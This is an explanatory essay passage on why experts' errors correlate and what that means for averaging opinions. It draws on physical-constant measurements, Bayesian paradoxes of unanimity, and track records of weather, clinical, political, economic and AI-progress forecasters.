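The ceiling exists because each expert's error has a part shared by all the experts and a part unique to that expert. Averaging removes the individual parts but not the shared part, and r is the fraction of the mean squared error that comes from the shared part. At r = 0.6, a second expert adds the equivalent of a quarter of an independent expert, a third adds about a ninth, and the thirteenth adds less than a hundredth.

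Adding a less accurate expert can therefore be better if that expert makes different mistakes. Suppose two experts each have a mean squared error of 100 and their errors correlate at 0.6, so their average has a mean squared error of 80. A third expert just like them would lower this to 73, while a third with a mean squared error of 150 whose errors are unrelated to theirs would lower it to 52. Experts with complementary strengths may even have negatively correlated errors, and at a correlation of −0.2, averaging two experts reduces error as much as averaging 2.5 independent ones.

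Shared error also makes a panel look more precise than it is. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, warns managers that ten similar forecasters may give them no more information than two or three independent ones. By the formula, that implies an error correlation between about 0.26 and 0.44. He adds that tightly clustered forecasts can make people underestimate the uncertainty. Suppose thirteen forecasters each have a typical error of 10 units and their errors correlate at 0.6. Their forecasts will usually scatter around their average by only about 6 units. Someone who assumed the forecasters were independent would divide that by the square root of 13 and expect the average to be within about 2 units of the truth, but its typical error is about 8.

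### Judgements can correlate when errors do not

In the formula, r must be the correlation between the experts' errors. Researchers often publish the correlation between the experts' judgements instead, which is usually higher because good experts' judgements are all close to the truth.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell to advertisers each year. They worked from the same five pieces of information, such as the number of pages advertisers had already booked. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. This figure doesn't show that the thirteen were equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters, even though the formula gives that result when 0.60 is put into it.

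If two experts are equally good and their errors are independent, the correlation between their judgements is the square of each one's correlation with the truth. Forecasters who each correlate at 0.775 with actual sales would therefore correlate at 0.60 with each other without sharing any error at all. For equally good experts, an equation in Broomell and Budescu's paper for removing the influence of the truth simplifies to

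error correlation = (correlation between judgements − validity²) / (1 − validity²)

where validity is each expert's correlation with the truth. The table applies this to thirteen forecasters whose forecasts correlate at 0.60.

| Validity of each forecaster | Error correlation | Thirteen are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
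| 0.775 | 0 | 13 | none |

Thirteen forecasters who agree to the same degree could thus be worth hardly more than one forecaster or as much as the full thirteen. We can't tell which without knowing how accurate they are.

Broomell and Budescu also collect correlations between experts from other fields: 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They suggest that consulting many experts is not worthwhile in many such cases. That is probably right for sports, where forecasters who correlate at 0.84 would each need a correlation of about 0.92 with the results for their errors to be independent. In medicine, each doctor would need a correlation of about 0.88 with the truth. The correlation between doctors does not show how much a second opinion adds unless we also know how strongly their judgments actually correlate with the truth.

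### Why experts' judgements correlate

Broomell and Budescu's main aim was to explain where these correlations come from. In their model, each expert's judgement is a weighted sum of the cues, as in Goldberg's equations, plus some random error. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If all pairs of cues are equally correlated, and two experts are equally noisy and spread their weights equally widely, then

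correlation between experts = (c + (1 − c) × overlap) / ((c + (1 − c) × concentration) × (1 + noise))

Here c is the correlation between cues. Overlap is the product of the two experts' weights for each cue, summed over all cues. Concentration is the sum of one expert's squared weights, which is 1 for an expert who uses a single cue. Noise is the variance of the expert's random error divided by the variance that comes from the cues.

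Suppose one doctor looks only at a patient's temperature and another only at a blood test. The overlap is 0 and the concentration is 1, so without noise the correlation between the doctors' judgments equals the correlation between the two cues. If the cues correlate at 0.8, the judgments do too, even though the doctors share no cue.

Now suppose both doctors use both cues, which correlate at 0.5. One gives them weights of two thirds and one third, and the other does the reverse. The overlap between their weights is 4/9 and the concentration of each doctor's weights is 5/9, so their judgments correlate at 0.93 even though they favor different cues. Adding independent noise to each doctor's judgment, with a quarter of the signal's variance, would reduce the correlation to 0.74.

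In most realistic conditions, experts' agreement depends more on the correlation between cues than on how similarly the experts weight them, and the effect of this correlation grows with the number of cues. An outsider seeking a useful second opinion should therefore look for an expert who will use different information, because one who only weights the same information differently will usually reach much the same answer.

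Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts who played in fantasy leagues. The experts judged the worth of unnamed players from a few statistics. They judged some of the players again a few days later, which let the researchers measure each expert's noise.

| Statistics provided | Correlation between cues | Predicted correlation between experts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
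| Five for batters | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Four for batters, loosely related | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Four for batters, closely related | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Five for pitchers | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The predictions were close, though each group had only three to five members. Experts with four loosely related batting statistics agreed more than those with five that were more closely related. The model predicted this because it also included the experts' weights and noise, so the correlation between cues does not fully explain how much experts agree.

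Broomell and Budescu find little support for the idea that experts' judgments correlate simply because the experts are accurate. They score agreement from 0, the lowest correlation that the experts' validity allows, to 1, perfect correlation. In their model the score is always at least 0.5 and usually well above it. But a score of 0 means the experts' errors are exact opposites. Experts with independent errors score 0.5, which is therefore not evidence of shared error.

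The baseball experts are better evidence. Their average score was 0.79, which implies an error correlation of about 0.58. Individually they were fairly accurate, with an average validity of 0.66, but by Clemen and Winkler's formula, any number of such experts would be worth at most about 1.7 independent ones.

The quality of the cues determines how worrying a correlation between experts is. In Broomell and Budescu's example, two experts correlate at 0.4. That is excellent if the cues are highly valid, because the experts agree no more than good experts must. With weak cues, the two are too similar, and someone seeking advice should be able to find a more informative pair.

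### Physical constants

Calculating the correlation between experts' errors requires something to check their answers against. Organisers of Cooke's expert panels, for example, include test questions with known answers. For the constants of physics, earlier measurements can be checked against later, much more precise ones.

The speed of light is the best-known case. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* traces the measurements from 1935, when Pease and Pearson published the results of an experiment that Albert Michelson had begun before he died. They timed light with a rotating mirror. Anderson and Hüttel then used an electrical method and got almost the same speed.

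| Measurement | Speed (km/s) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | ±6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | ±15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | ±10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | ±14 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 |

The first four results average 299,773 km/s, and all lie within 3 km/s of that average. The average is about 19.5 km/s too low compared with the 299,792.5 km/s that an international radio union adopted in 1957. Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias, here about 380, and variance, here 4.5, so shared bias accounts for about 99% of it.

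In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. In 1957 he noted that eight results, by six investigators using four methods, had agreed twice as closely as their stated errors implied. He would not have expected different methods to have remaining errors of about the same size and in the same direction.

Birge's explanation was that a precise experiment at first gives results far from the accepted value because of faults in the apparatus. The investigator finds and corrects these faults until the result comes close to the accepted value, and "then he stops". Each correction may be sound, but deciding when to stop in this way biases the result and makes it depend on earlier ones, even if the apparatus is entirely different.

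Isaac thinks Birge contributed to the error. Birge arrived at the ±6 for the 1935 experiment by separating good observations from bad ones. The scatter of all the observations would have given ±13.3, which would have put the true speed only about 1.4 standard deviations from the experiment's result.

Radar helped to expose the mistake. Carl Aslakson was using it to measure long distances in the United States, and the results disagreed with ground surveys. After checking the equipment and the calculations, he calculated the speed that would fit the surveyed distances and got 299,792.4. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same discrepancy and got 299,792.3. These two close results deserved more trust than the earlier agreement because they contradicted the accepted value and were based on surveyed distances.

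Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, showed that measurements of other constants had problems similar to those of the speed of light. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Before 1973, six measurements of a quantity describing a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have consistently differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found an explanation in the experimental procedures.

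*Hubble tensions* (2022) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's account of what happened after Millikan measured the electron's charge. Each new value was a little higher than the last, until the values settled at a higher number. If the later experimenters had worked independently with better methods, their results should have scattered around the right value from the start.

Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes an even clearer case of influence. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas expected a magnetic property of the electron to have a value of 1, and they measured 1.02. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Samuel Barnett independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported between 1.1 and 1.4. An outsider who counted Barnett's later result as a second opinion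 in favour of 1 would have been more confident in the wrong value than one who had never heard of it.

Jeng also reports a case in which the experimenters knew what answer they should get. Several laboratories compared the theoretical unit of electrical resistance with the standard kept by the US National Bureau of Standards, and the ratio should have been 1. Henrion and Fischhoff found that the results clustered so closely around 1 that, given the stated errors, the chance of this happening was only 1 in 200. For the other constants they examined, the results were more scattered than the stated errors implied.

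### How often physicists underestimate their errors

*Systematic errors* push every reading in one experiment the same way. They can make results from different laboratories scatter unusually widely if the errors differ between laboratories, or agree unusually closely if the laboratories share them. Youden observed in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the errors they had stated.

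Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared early measurements in particle and nuclear physics with recent ones that were at least four times as precise. If the stated errors had been right, about 5% of the early results would have missed by more than two standard errors, but between 15% and 30% did. These figures exclude misses of ten standard errors or more.

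In the largest study, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of results for the same quantity. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. The actual shares were 2.0% in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics, 3.3% in nuclear physics and 7.8% for physical constants.

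The share was highest, at 12%, when laboratories tested the same sample or standard without knowing the expected value or one another's results. Some of these were ordinary commercial laboratories, but the share was still 6.2% in comparisons between national laboratories. Physicists elsewhere may get closer results because they know roughly what to expect. If so, some of the better agreement in particle physics reflects influence rather than accuracy. Bailey's comparison cannot separate this effect from differences in the quality of the work.

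Measurements that look separate may also share data and assumptions. López-Corredoira (2024), in *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, analysed 163 values of the Hubble constant (the universe's expansion rate) published between 1976 and 2019. He found that 11.7% of them lay more than three stated errors from the weighted average, when 0.27% should have. Many of the values came from studies that updated earlier ones and shared their data and assumptions, so the 163 values represented far fewer independent opinions. The average may also share some of their errors, in which case the percentage lying that far from the true value could be higher or lower.

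When experts disagree openly, they can at least allow for the disagreement in their stated uncertainty. *Reliable uncertainties in indirect measurements* (2017) describes eleven measurements of Newton's gravitational constant, at most four of which overlapped at any value. The committee that recommends values for physical constants saw no good reason to discard any of them, so it multiplied all their uncertainties by 14. A committee in 1941 would have had no such warning about the speed of light, because the measurements agreed.

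These cases are famous partly because they are extreme, and they do not make agreement in physics worthless. The Particle Data Group, which compiles the properties of particles, plots how its accepted values have changed over time. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes the group's view that most of these plots show "a dull progression" towards greater precision, with later values consistent with the first ones, though the blogger disagrees.

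Some physicists now *blind* their analysis so that they can't stop at the expected answer. Someone adds a secret number to the data, and the physicists make all their corrections before they learn what it was. Jeng describes a group that had apparently found particles with exactly one third of an electron's charge, as the theory of quarks predicts. When the group repeated the analysis blind, it got 0.189 and 0.253, which no major theory predicts. In a recent experiment on the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, six groups analysed the data with separate secret offsets. Isaac reports that an outsider had also altered the rate of the experiment's clock, and the team learned the true rate only after deciding to publish.

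In *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, Sahin and Özcan (2026) checked nearly 400 graphs from searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. If there are no new particles to find, the observed limits should fall inside the wider of two published bands about 95.4% of the time. They did so 95.3% of the time for one team, CMS, and 99.2% of the time for the other, ATLAS, whose bands were if anything too wide. This is good evidence that physicists can state their uncertainty fairly, and blind analysis, which is common at the collider, may help explain why. It does not test whether the two teams share an error.

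### When another agreeing witness lowers confidence

In Clemen and Winkler's formula, each additional expert adds less than the one before but never makes the panel worse, as long as r is below 1 and all the experts are equally good. The formula assumes that r is known. In practice, an outsider may be unsure whether a single problem has affected all the experts, and very strong agreement can be evidence that one has.

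*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test looks for a trace element in British clay and gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element to their clay. These pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made, and half of them are British.

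Before any tests, the chance that the pot is British and uncontaminated is 0.495, and the chance that it is British and contaminated is 0.005. The same figures apply to Italy. If n tests all come back positive, Bayes' rule gives

P(British) = (0.495 × 0.7^n + 0.005 × 0.9^n) / (0.495 × 0.7^n + 0.495 × 0.3^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n)

| Tests, all positive | British, if contamination were impossible | British, with 1% contamination | Pot is contaminated |
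|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% | 4% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90.0% | 20% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 62.3% | 75% |

Confidence that the pot is British peaks at five positive tests and then falls towards 50%. Each test fails 30% of the time, so an ordinary British pot would very rarely test positive twenty times in a row. A contaminated pot would do so about 12% of the time, which makes contamination the more likely explanation after twenty positives. If the pot is contaminated, the tests can't show where it was made.

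Mixed results can therefore be more convincing than unanimous ones. If fourteen of the twenty tests were positive and six negative, as one would expect from a working test with a 30% error rate, the probability that the pot is British would be 99.8%.

Confidence falls as positives accumulate only because contamination produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. If each test on an uncontaminated pot were right 95% of the time, five positives would make British origin 99.2% likely, and twenty would raise that to 99.7%. Dellsén's suspicion of unanimous experts has the same limit. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the tests still worked slightly on contaminated pots, confidence would fall at first but eventually rise again as the weak evidence built up.

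Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. In an experiment with simulated crimes, witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% picked somebody anyway, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six would have about a 13% chance of being chosen. They then assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses in a biased line-up choose the suspect 90% of the time.

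If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect. It falls to about 59% with ten agreeing witnesses and 52% with thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues see an ancient precedent for distrusting unanimity in the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, which had 23 judges for most capital cases. Conviction required at least 13 votes, but according to the Talmud, a defendant whom all the judges found guilty went free. In their model of the court, each judge normally votes to convict a guilty defendant 75% of the time and an innocent one 14% of the time. In biased proceedings, each judge votes to convict 95% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If 1% of trials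 are biased, guilt is only about 59% likely after a unanimous vote to convict, compared with 99% after 20 votes out of 23. The rule would still have allowed a conviction by 22 votes, when guilt is about 79% likely.

The model also implies, less plausibly, that with the same figures a vote of 13 to 10 would make guilt more than 99.9% likely, though few people would want to execute someone on such a divided vote. The probability is this high because the model treats the judges as independent whenever the proceedings are fair. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that judges who talk to one another would not be independent, and they do not expect their exact curves to be correct. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court must delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

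The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a broader objection in *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*. He called the mathematics interesting and most of the conclusions reasonable, but he found no data on real police line-ups in the paper and saw no reason to trust its results about them. He was also disturbed by how readily people apply particular mathematical results to real situations.

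This objection to the numbers is fair. The witnesses' error rates come from an experiment, but Gunn and colleagues chose the 1% failure rate and the 90% themselves. They suspect that 1% is too low, because an official British report had already noted that line-ups can be biased towards one person. The model doesn't justify distrusting the fourth witness in real courts. But the general point holds as long as a shared failure is possible and makes witnesses agree more often than a guilty suspect would. As a reader of Gelman's post observed, this can happen when the police do nothing wrong. If the culprit had one striking feature and an innocent suspect has it too, every witness may honestly pick the suspect.

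Another example from Gunn and colleagues concerns encryption software, which needs large prime numbers. It checks each candidate with a test that passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After 64 independent rounds, the chance of wrongly accepting a non-prime should be at most about 3 in 10^39. But a random memory error can alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues use Google's records of memory faults to estimate that the chance of this is about 2.6 in 10^13 for a program that stays in memory for a month. Error-correcting memory can reduce the risk below that figure, but further rounds cannot, because they all run on the same faulty program.

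## How accurate experts are where outcomes come back

Finding a factor of an accepted number would immediately expose the memory fault, which repeating the test would never reveal. Outcomes can expose experts' shared errors in the same way. If feedback makes experts accurate, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition imply, professions that learn their results quickly and clearly should do better than those that learn them late or never. Researchers have checked the predictions of weather forecasters, clinicians, political experts and economists, who differ greatly in how soon they find out whether they were right.

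### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities to the public nationwide since 1965. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% finds out within a day whether it rained, but one day's outcome can't show whether 70% was the right number. Researchers therefore group forecasts by stated probability. Forecasters are *well calibrated* if rain falls on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance, about 20% of the days they gave a 20% chance, and so on.

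Larrick and Feiler report that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. On many other questions, people who are 90% sure are right only about 70% of the time. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from programmes in the United States that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses, who also learn their results quickly, are almost as well calibrated.

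A well-calibrated forecast may still not be useful. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200, and three forecasters each give a probability of rain for every day. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Days with rain | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
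|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all 200 days | 60 | Yes | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 50 days, 10% on 150 days | 45 and 15 | Yes | 0.09 |
| C | 100% on 50 days, 0% on 150 days | 45 and 15 | No | 0.10 |

Forecaster A only repeats the local average. B distinguishes wet days from dry ones and correctly estimates how often it will be wrong. C distinguishes them just as well but is overconfident, and still scores far better than A. A panel of forecasters like A would always agree, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

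Murphy and Winkler later examined the National Weather Service's rain forecasts for all these qualities in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992). The forecasts were fairly well calibrated and showed skill, but fell somewhat short in accuracy and in separating wet days from dry. The 90% figure therefore slightly overstates how good the forecasters were.

In Stewart, Roebber and Bosart's study of temperature and precipitation forecasts, the forecasters were accurate and agreed closely with one another, as one would expect when everyone has good cues. The study doesn't show whether they were more accurate on the days when they agreed more.

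Weather forecasters have both valid cues and quick feedback, so their success alone can't show how much each contributes.

### Clinicians and statistical rules

Clinical psychologists may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising psychologists diagnosed patients no more accurately than psychology students. Emergency doctors get more feedback, since they see what happens to a patient in the first hours. But they often don't see the long-term result, which also depends on later treatment and on what the patient does. The patients who come back are not typical of those they treated.

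In the studies that Meehl reviewed in 1954, statistical rules beat human judges almost every time. Later reviews covered many more studies and found more ties. In the review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, formulas beat experts in 46%, tied with them in 48%, and lost in 6%. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts in that review and about 13% more accurate in a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues.

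The 54% is a weaker defence of clinicians than it sounds. A formula costs almost nothing to use, and the clinicians often had information it lacked, such as an impression from an interview. A tie means their extra information and years of training made their predictions no more accurate than the formula's. Still, a patient whose doctor has no formula for the problem loses only a little accuracy by relying on the doctor's judgement.

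The results fit the claim about feedback, because a statistical rule usually gets its weights from hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, so it in effect incorporates feedback that the clinician never received. But this can't fully explain the rule's advantage, because even randomly chosen weights, applied consistently, beat the experts in Yu and Kuncel's hiring data.

In data from Kurvers and colleagues, the radiologists and dermatologists who decided most like their colleagues also tended to be more accurate. Goldberg's study of psychologists shows a limit to this pattern. Those close to the group's average avoided the worst results, but they weighted the evidence in the same mistaken way as the group.

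### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s, and had to wait years to check many of them. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. They typically gave a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

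The experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Those who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one. Larrick and Feiler describe political pundits as only marginally better than novices, and point out that pundits' results come late and are open to interpretation. Political events also tend to have unique causes, so there are few similar cases to learn from.

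In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began a series of tournaments that changed some of these conditions. The questions had clear answers and deadlines, usually within months, and the organisers scored every forecast. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran one of the competing groups as an experiment. They randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training in probability, and some to teams. Training reduced errors by roughly a tenth, and teams did better than people working alone. The top 2%, called superforecasters, stayed ahead the following year, when people who had merely been lucky would have fallen back towards the average.

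Scoring matters because forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect 0.21 by saying 70% but 0.30 by saying 100%. A television pundit, whose audience may prefer certainty, has no such reason to say 70%.

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, developed a way to select forecasters by what they add to a group. They score the group's average forecast from 0 to 100. For a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score. They then recalculate the score without one member. That member's *contribution* is the difference between the two scores, averaged over all the questions the member answered.

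Suppose four people give an event a 20% chance, a fifth gives it 80%, and it happens. The group's average is 32%, which scores 53.8. Without the fifth person the average is 20% and the score is 36, so that person contributed 17.8 points. Without one of the other four, the average rises to 35% and the score to 57.8, so each of them contributed minus 4.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast current events up to six months ahead. They calculated contributions for the 420 who had answered at least ten questions, kept those with positive contributions, and gave the larger contributors more weight. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than both the plain average and an average weighted by each person's own past accuracy. The method also worked on 13 years of professional forecasts that the European Central Bank had collected for two economic indicators.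 Budescu and Chen explain the results by suggesting that forecasters mostly do well or badly together, so it is hard to tell from individual records who knew something the others did not.

The method of Kurvers and colleagues, which picks out the people who agree most with the rest, worked well on geopolitical forecasts. It is compatible with the method above because the two apply in different situations. When nobody has any results, agreement helps to separate competent forecasters from poor ones. Once results are available, they also show which dissenters were right, and those people are more valuable to the group than another member of the majority.

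### Economists and recessions

Professional economists forecast how much a country's output will grow in a given year. Preliminary figures usually come out soon after the year ends, although statisticians may revise them for years. This is much better feedback than most clinicians get, but it comes only once a year, and an economist who follows one country for twenty years might see only two or three recessions.

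An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, which gave them 153 recessions. For each year they used the average of private economists' forecasts, which the industry calls the consensus forecast even when the economists disagree.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
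|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 points |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 2.01 points |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 0.41 points |

In April of the year before, the average forecast predicted a recession only 13 times, and most of those predictions were wrong. By the following October, economists had lowered their forecasts for 134 of the 153 recession years, but by far too little. Loungani's earlier article on the 1990s, *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (2000), called the record of failure "virtually unblemished".

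The International Monetary Fund's forecasts would have added very little as a second opinion. They anticipated 6 of the recessions by the first date and 17 by the second. An and colleagues found the two sets of forecasts virtually identical, so agreement between them mostly meant that both would miss the same recessions.

An and colleagues consider two explanations for why economists fail to predict recessions. Economists may lack the information to foresee a recession, or they may have it but fear for their reputations if they predict one that never comes. Economists also underestimated strong booms, which a fear of wrongly predicting bad news would not explain. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that lack of information is the main problem, though they add that forecasters may be slow to absorb both good and bad news.

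Economists can also agree on a recession that doesn't happen. In October 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a US recession within twelve months at 100%, according to *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (Axios, 2023). *Why So Many Economists Were Wrong About Recession* (Cowen, 2023) cites a poll from the end of 2022 in which 85% of economists predicted a recession in 2023. In February 2023, *Economists revise U.S. recession forecast* (Rugaber, 2023) reported a smaller majority, 58%, in a survey of 48 business economists. There was no recession, which refutes the forecast of 100%, although one wrong year wouldn't discredit a forecaster who had given a 60% chance.

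### When economists agreed more

Loungani and Tamirisa (2009), in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, found that economists' forecasts made a year ahead cluster around the historical average, and spread out towards the actual results only as the year goes on. The early forecasts resemble those of Forecaster A, who gives the same probability of rain every day, and economists may agree at that stage because none of them knows much about the coming year.

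Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, tested directly whether closer agreement meant greater accuracy. They used data from a newsletter that has surveyed about 50 professional forecasters of the US economy every month since 1976. The table gives their results for forecasts made 18 months before the end of the year being forecast.

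| | 1977–1993 | 1994–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the forecasts | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Average error of the panel's average | 1.13 points | 1.27 points |
| Average error from assuming last year's growth would repeat | 2.08 points | 1.51 points |
| Years in which growth fell outside every forecast | 2 of 17 | 9 of 18 |
| Shared part of a typical forecaster's squared error | 46% | 71% |

The forecasters' disagreement fell by 70% in the second period, but the error of their average rose slightly, from 1.13 to 1.27. That increase is too small to be statistically significant over so few years. The stronger evidence is that the panel's advantage over the naive method fell from 46% to 16%. Forecasting should have been easier in the second period because growth was steadier, and the naive method's error was indeed smaller (third row).

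The shared part in the last row is the panel's squared bias. Averaging helps most when forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. If two economists predict growth of 2% and 4% and it turns out to be 3.5%, they are wrong by 1 point on average, but the average of their forecasts is wrong by only half a point. If growth is 5%, averaging doesn't help, because both errors are 2 points. In half the years after 1993, the whole panel erred in the same direction.

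Whether agreement among economists indicated accuracy depended on how far ahead they were forecasting. Ferderer and Freedman compared the years from 1986 to 2011 for forecasts made at each horizon from one to 24 months ahead, using two versions of the official growth figures. At 14 months or less, closer agreement went with smaller errors in 27 of 28 comparisons, although only five of these results were statistically significant. At 15 months or more, closer agreement went with larger errors in all 20 comparisons, and nine of these results were statistically significant.

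The short-range result makes sense because news about the year reaches everybody and brings the forecasts closer together and closer to the truth. For the long range, Ferderer and Freedman suspect *herding*, meaning forecasters copied one another or adopted the same models. One firm on the panel gave its clients a computer version of its model and encouraged them to start from the firm's forecast or the panel's average. The firm won the panel's accuracy award for 1993 and 1995. The panel then underestimated growth by about 2 points in each year from 1997 to 2000, when productivity rose in a way the firm's type of model handled poorly.

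The explanation is plausible, but few independent cases support it. The four years from 1997 to 2000 probably reflect one repeated mistake, and 2008 and 2009 belong to one financial crisis. Forecasters who never looked at one another's work might still have been wrong in both periods. Still, the range of forecasts for 2008 was the narrowest in the whole period studied, and anyone who took that as a sign of certainty would have been badly misled.

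*Copycats and Common Swings* (Gallo, Granger and Jeon, 2002) provides more direct evidence that economists influence one another. It examines monthly forecasts for the United States, Britain and Japan from 1993 to 1996. For 19 of 31 forecasters of the British economy, the previous month's group average had a significant effect on the next forecast, even after accounting for the forecaster's own previous figure. Moving towards the average can be sensible, since it is usually more accurate than one person's estimate, but each forecaster who does so adds less new information. Gallo and colleagues conclude that full agreement is not evidence of a particularly good forecast.

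### Whether skill carries over to new questions

An expert's track record is useful to an outsider only if the skill behind it applies to the question at hand, and some differences between track records don't reflect skill. Larrick and Feiler note that American football teams can judge young players fairly well, since the players they choose early in the draft tend to have better careers. But no team is reliably better at this than the others, so a team that chose very well last year will probably do no better than average next year.

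Superforecasters have passed a stricter test. Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, considers people as superforecasters only after they have answered at least 100 questions, according to its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. Most such questions have been about world events in the near future. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent test on a different subject.

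In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 alongside superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public. His forecasts on the two tests in the table were higher than most people's but still too low.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
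|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

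Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

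Three groups with very different knowledge and records all erred in the same direction, so combining their forecasts would not have helped much. Averaging economists' forecasts did not help for the same reason when growth fell outside the whole panel's range. The forecasters chosen for past accuracy did no better than the public here, and people who knew the subject did better than both.

But these questions are not separate tests of skill, so the four misses in the table may count for little more than one. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which can be reasonable. If a score is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, a forecast of 40% is certain to be wrong by 20 points but has the smallest expected squared error. The faster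 trend continued, so every forecast of this kind was too low.

Other forecasts of AI were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, by 20 points. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on total output and employment by late 2026.

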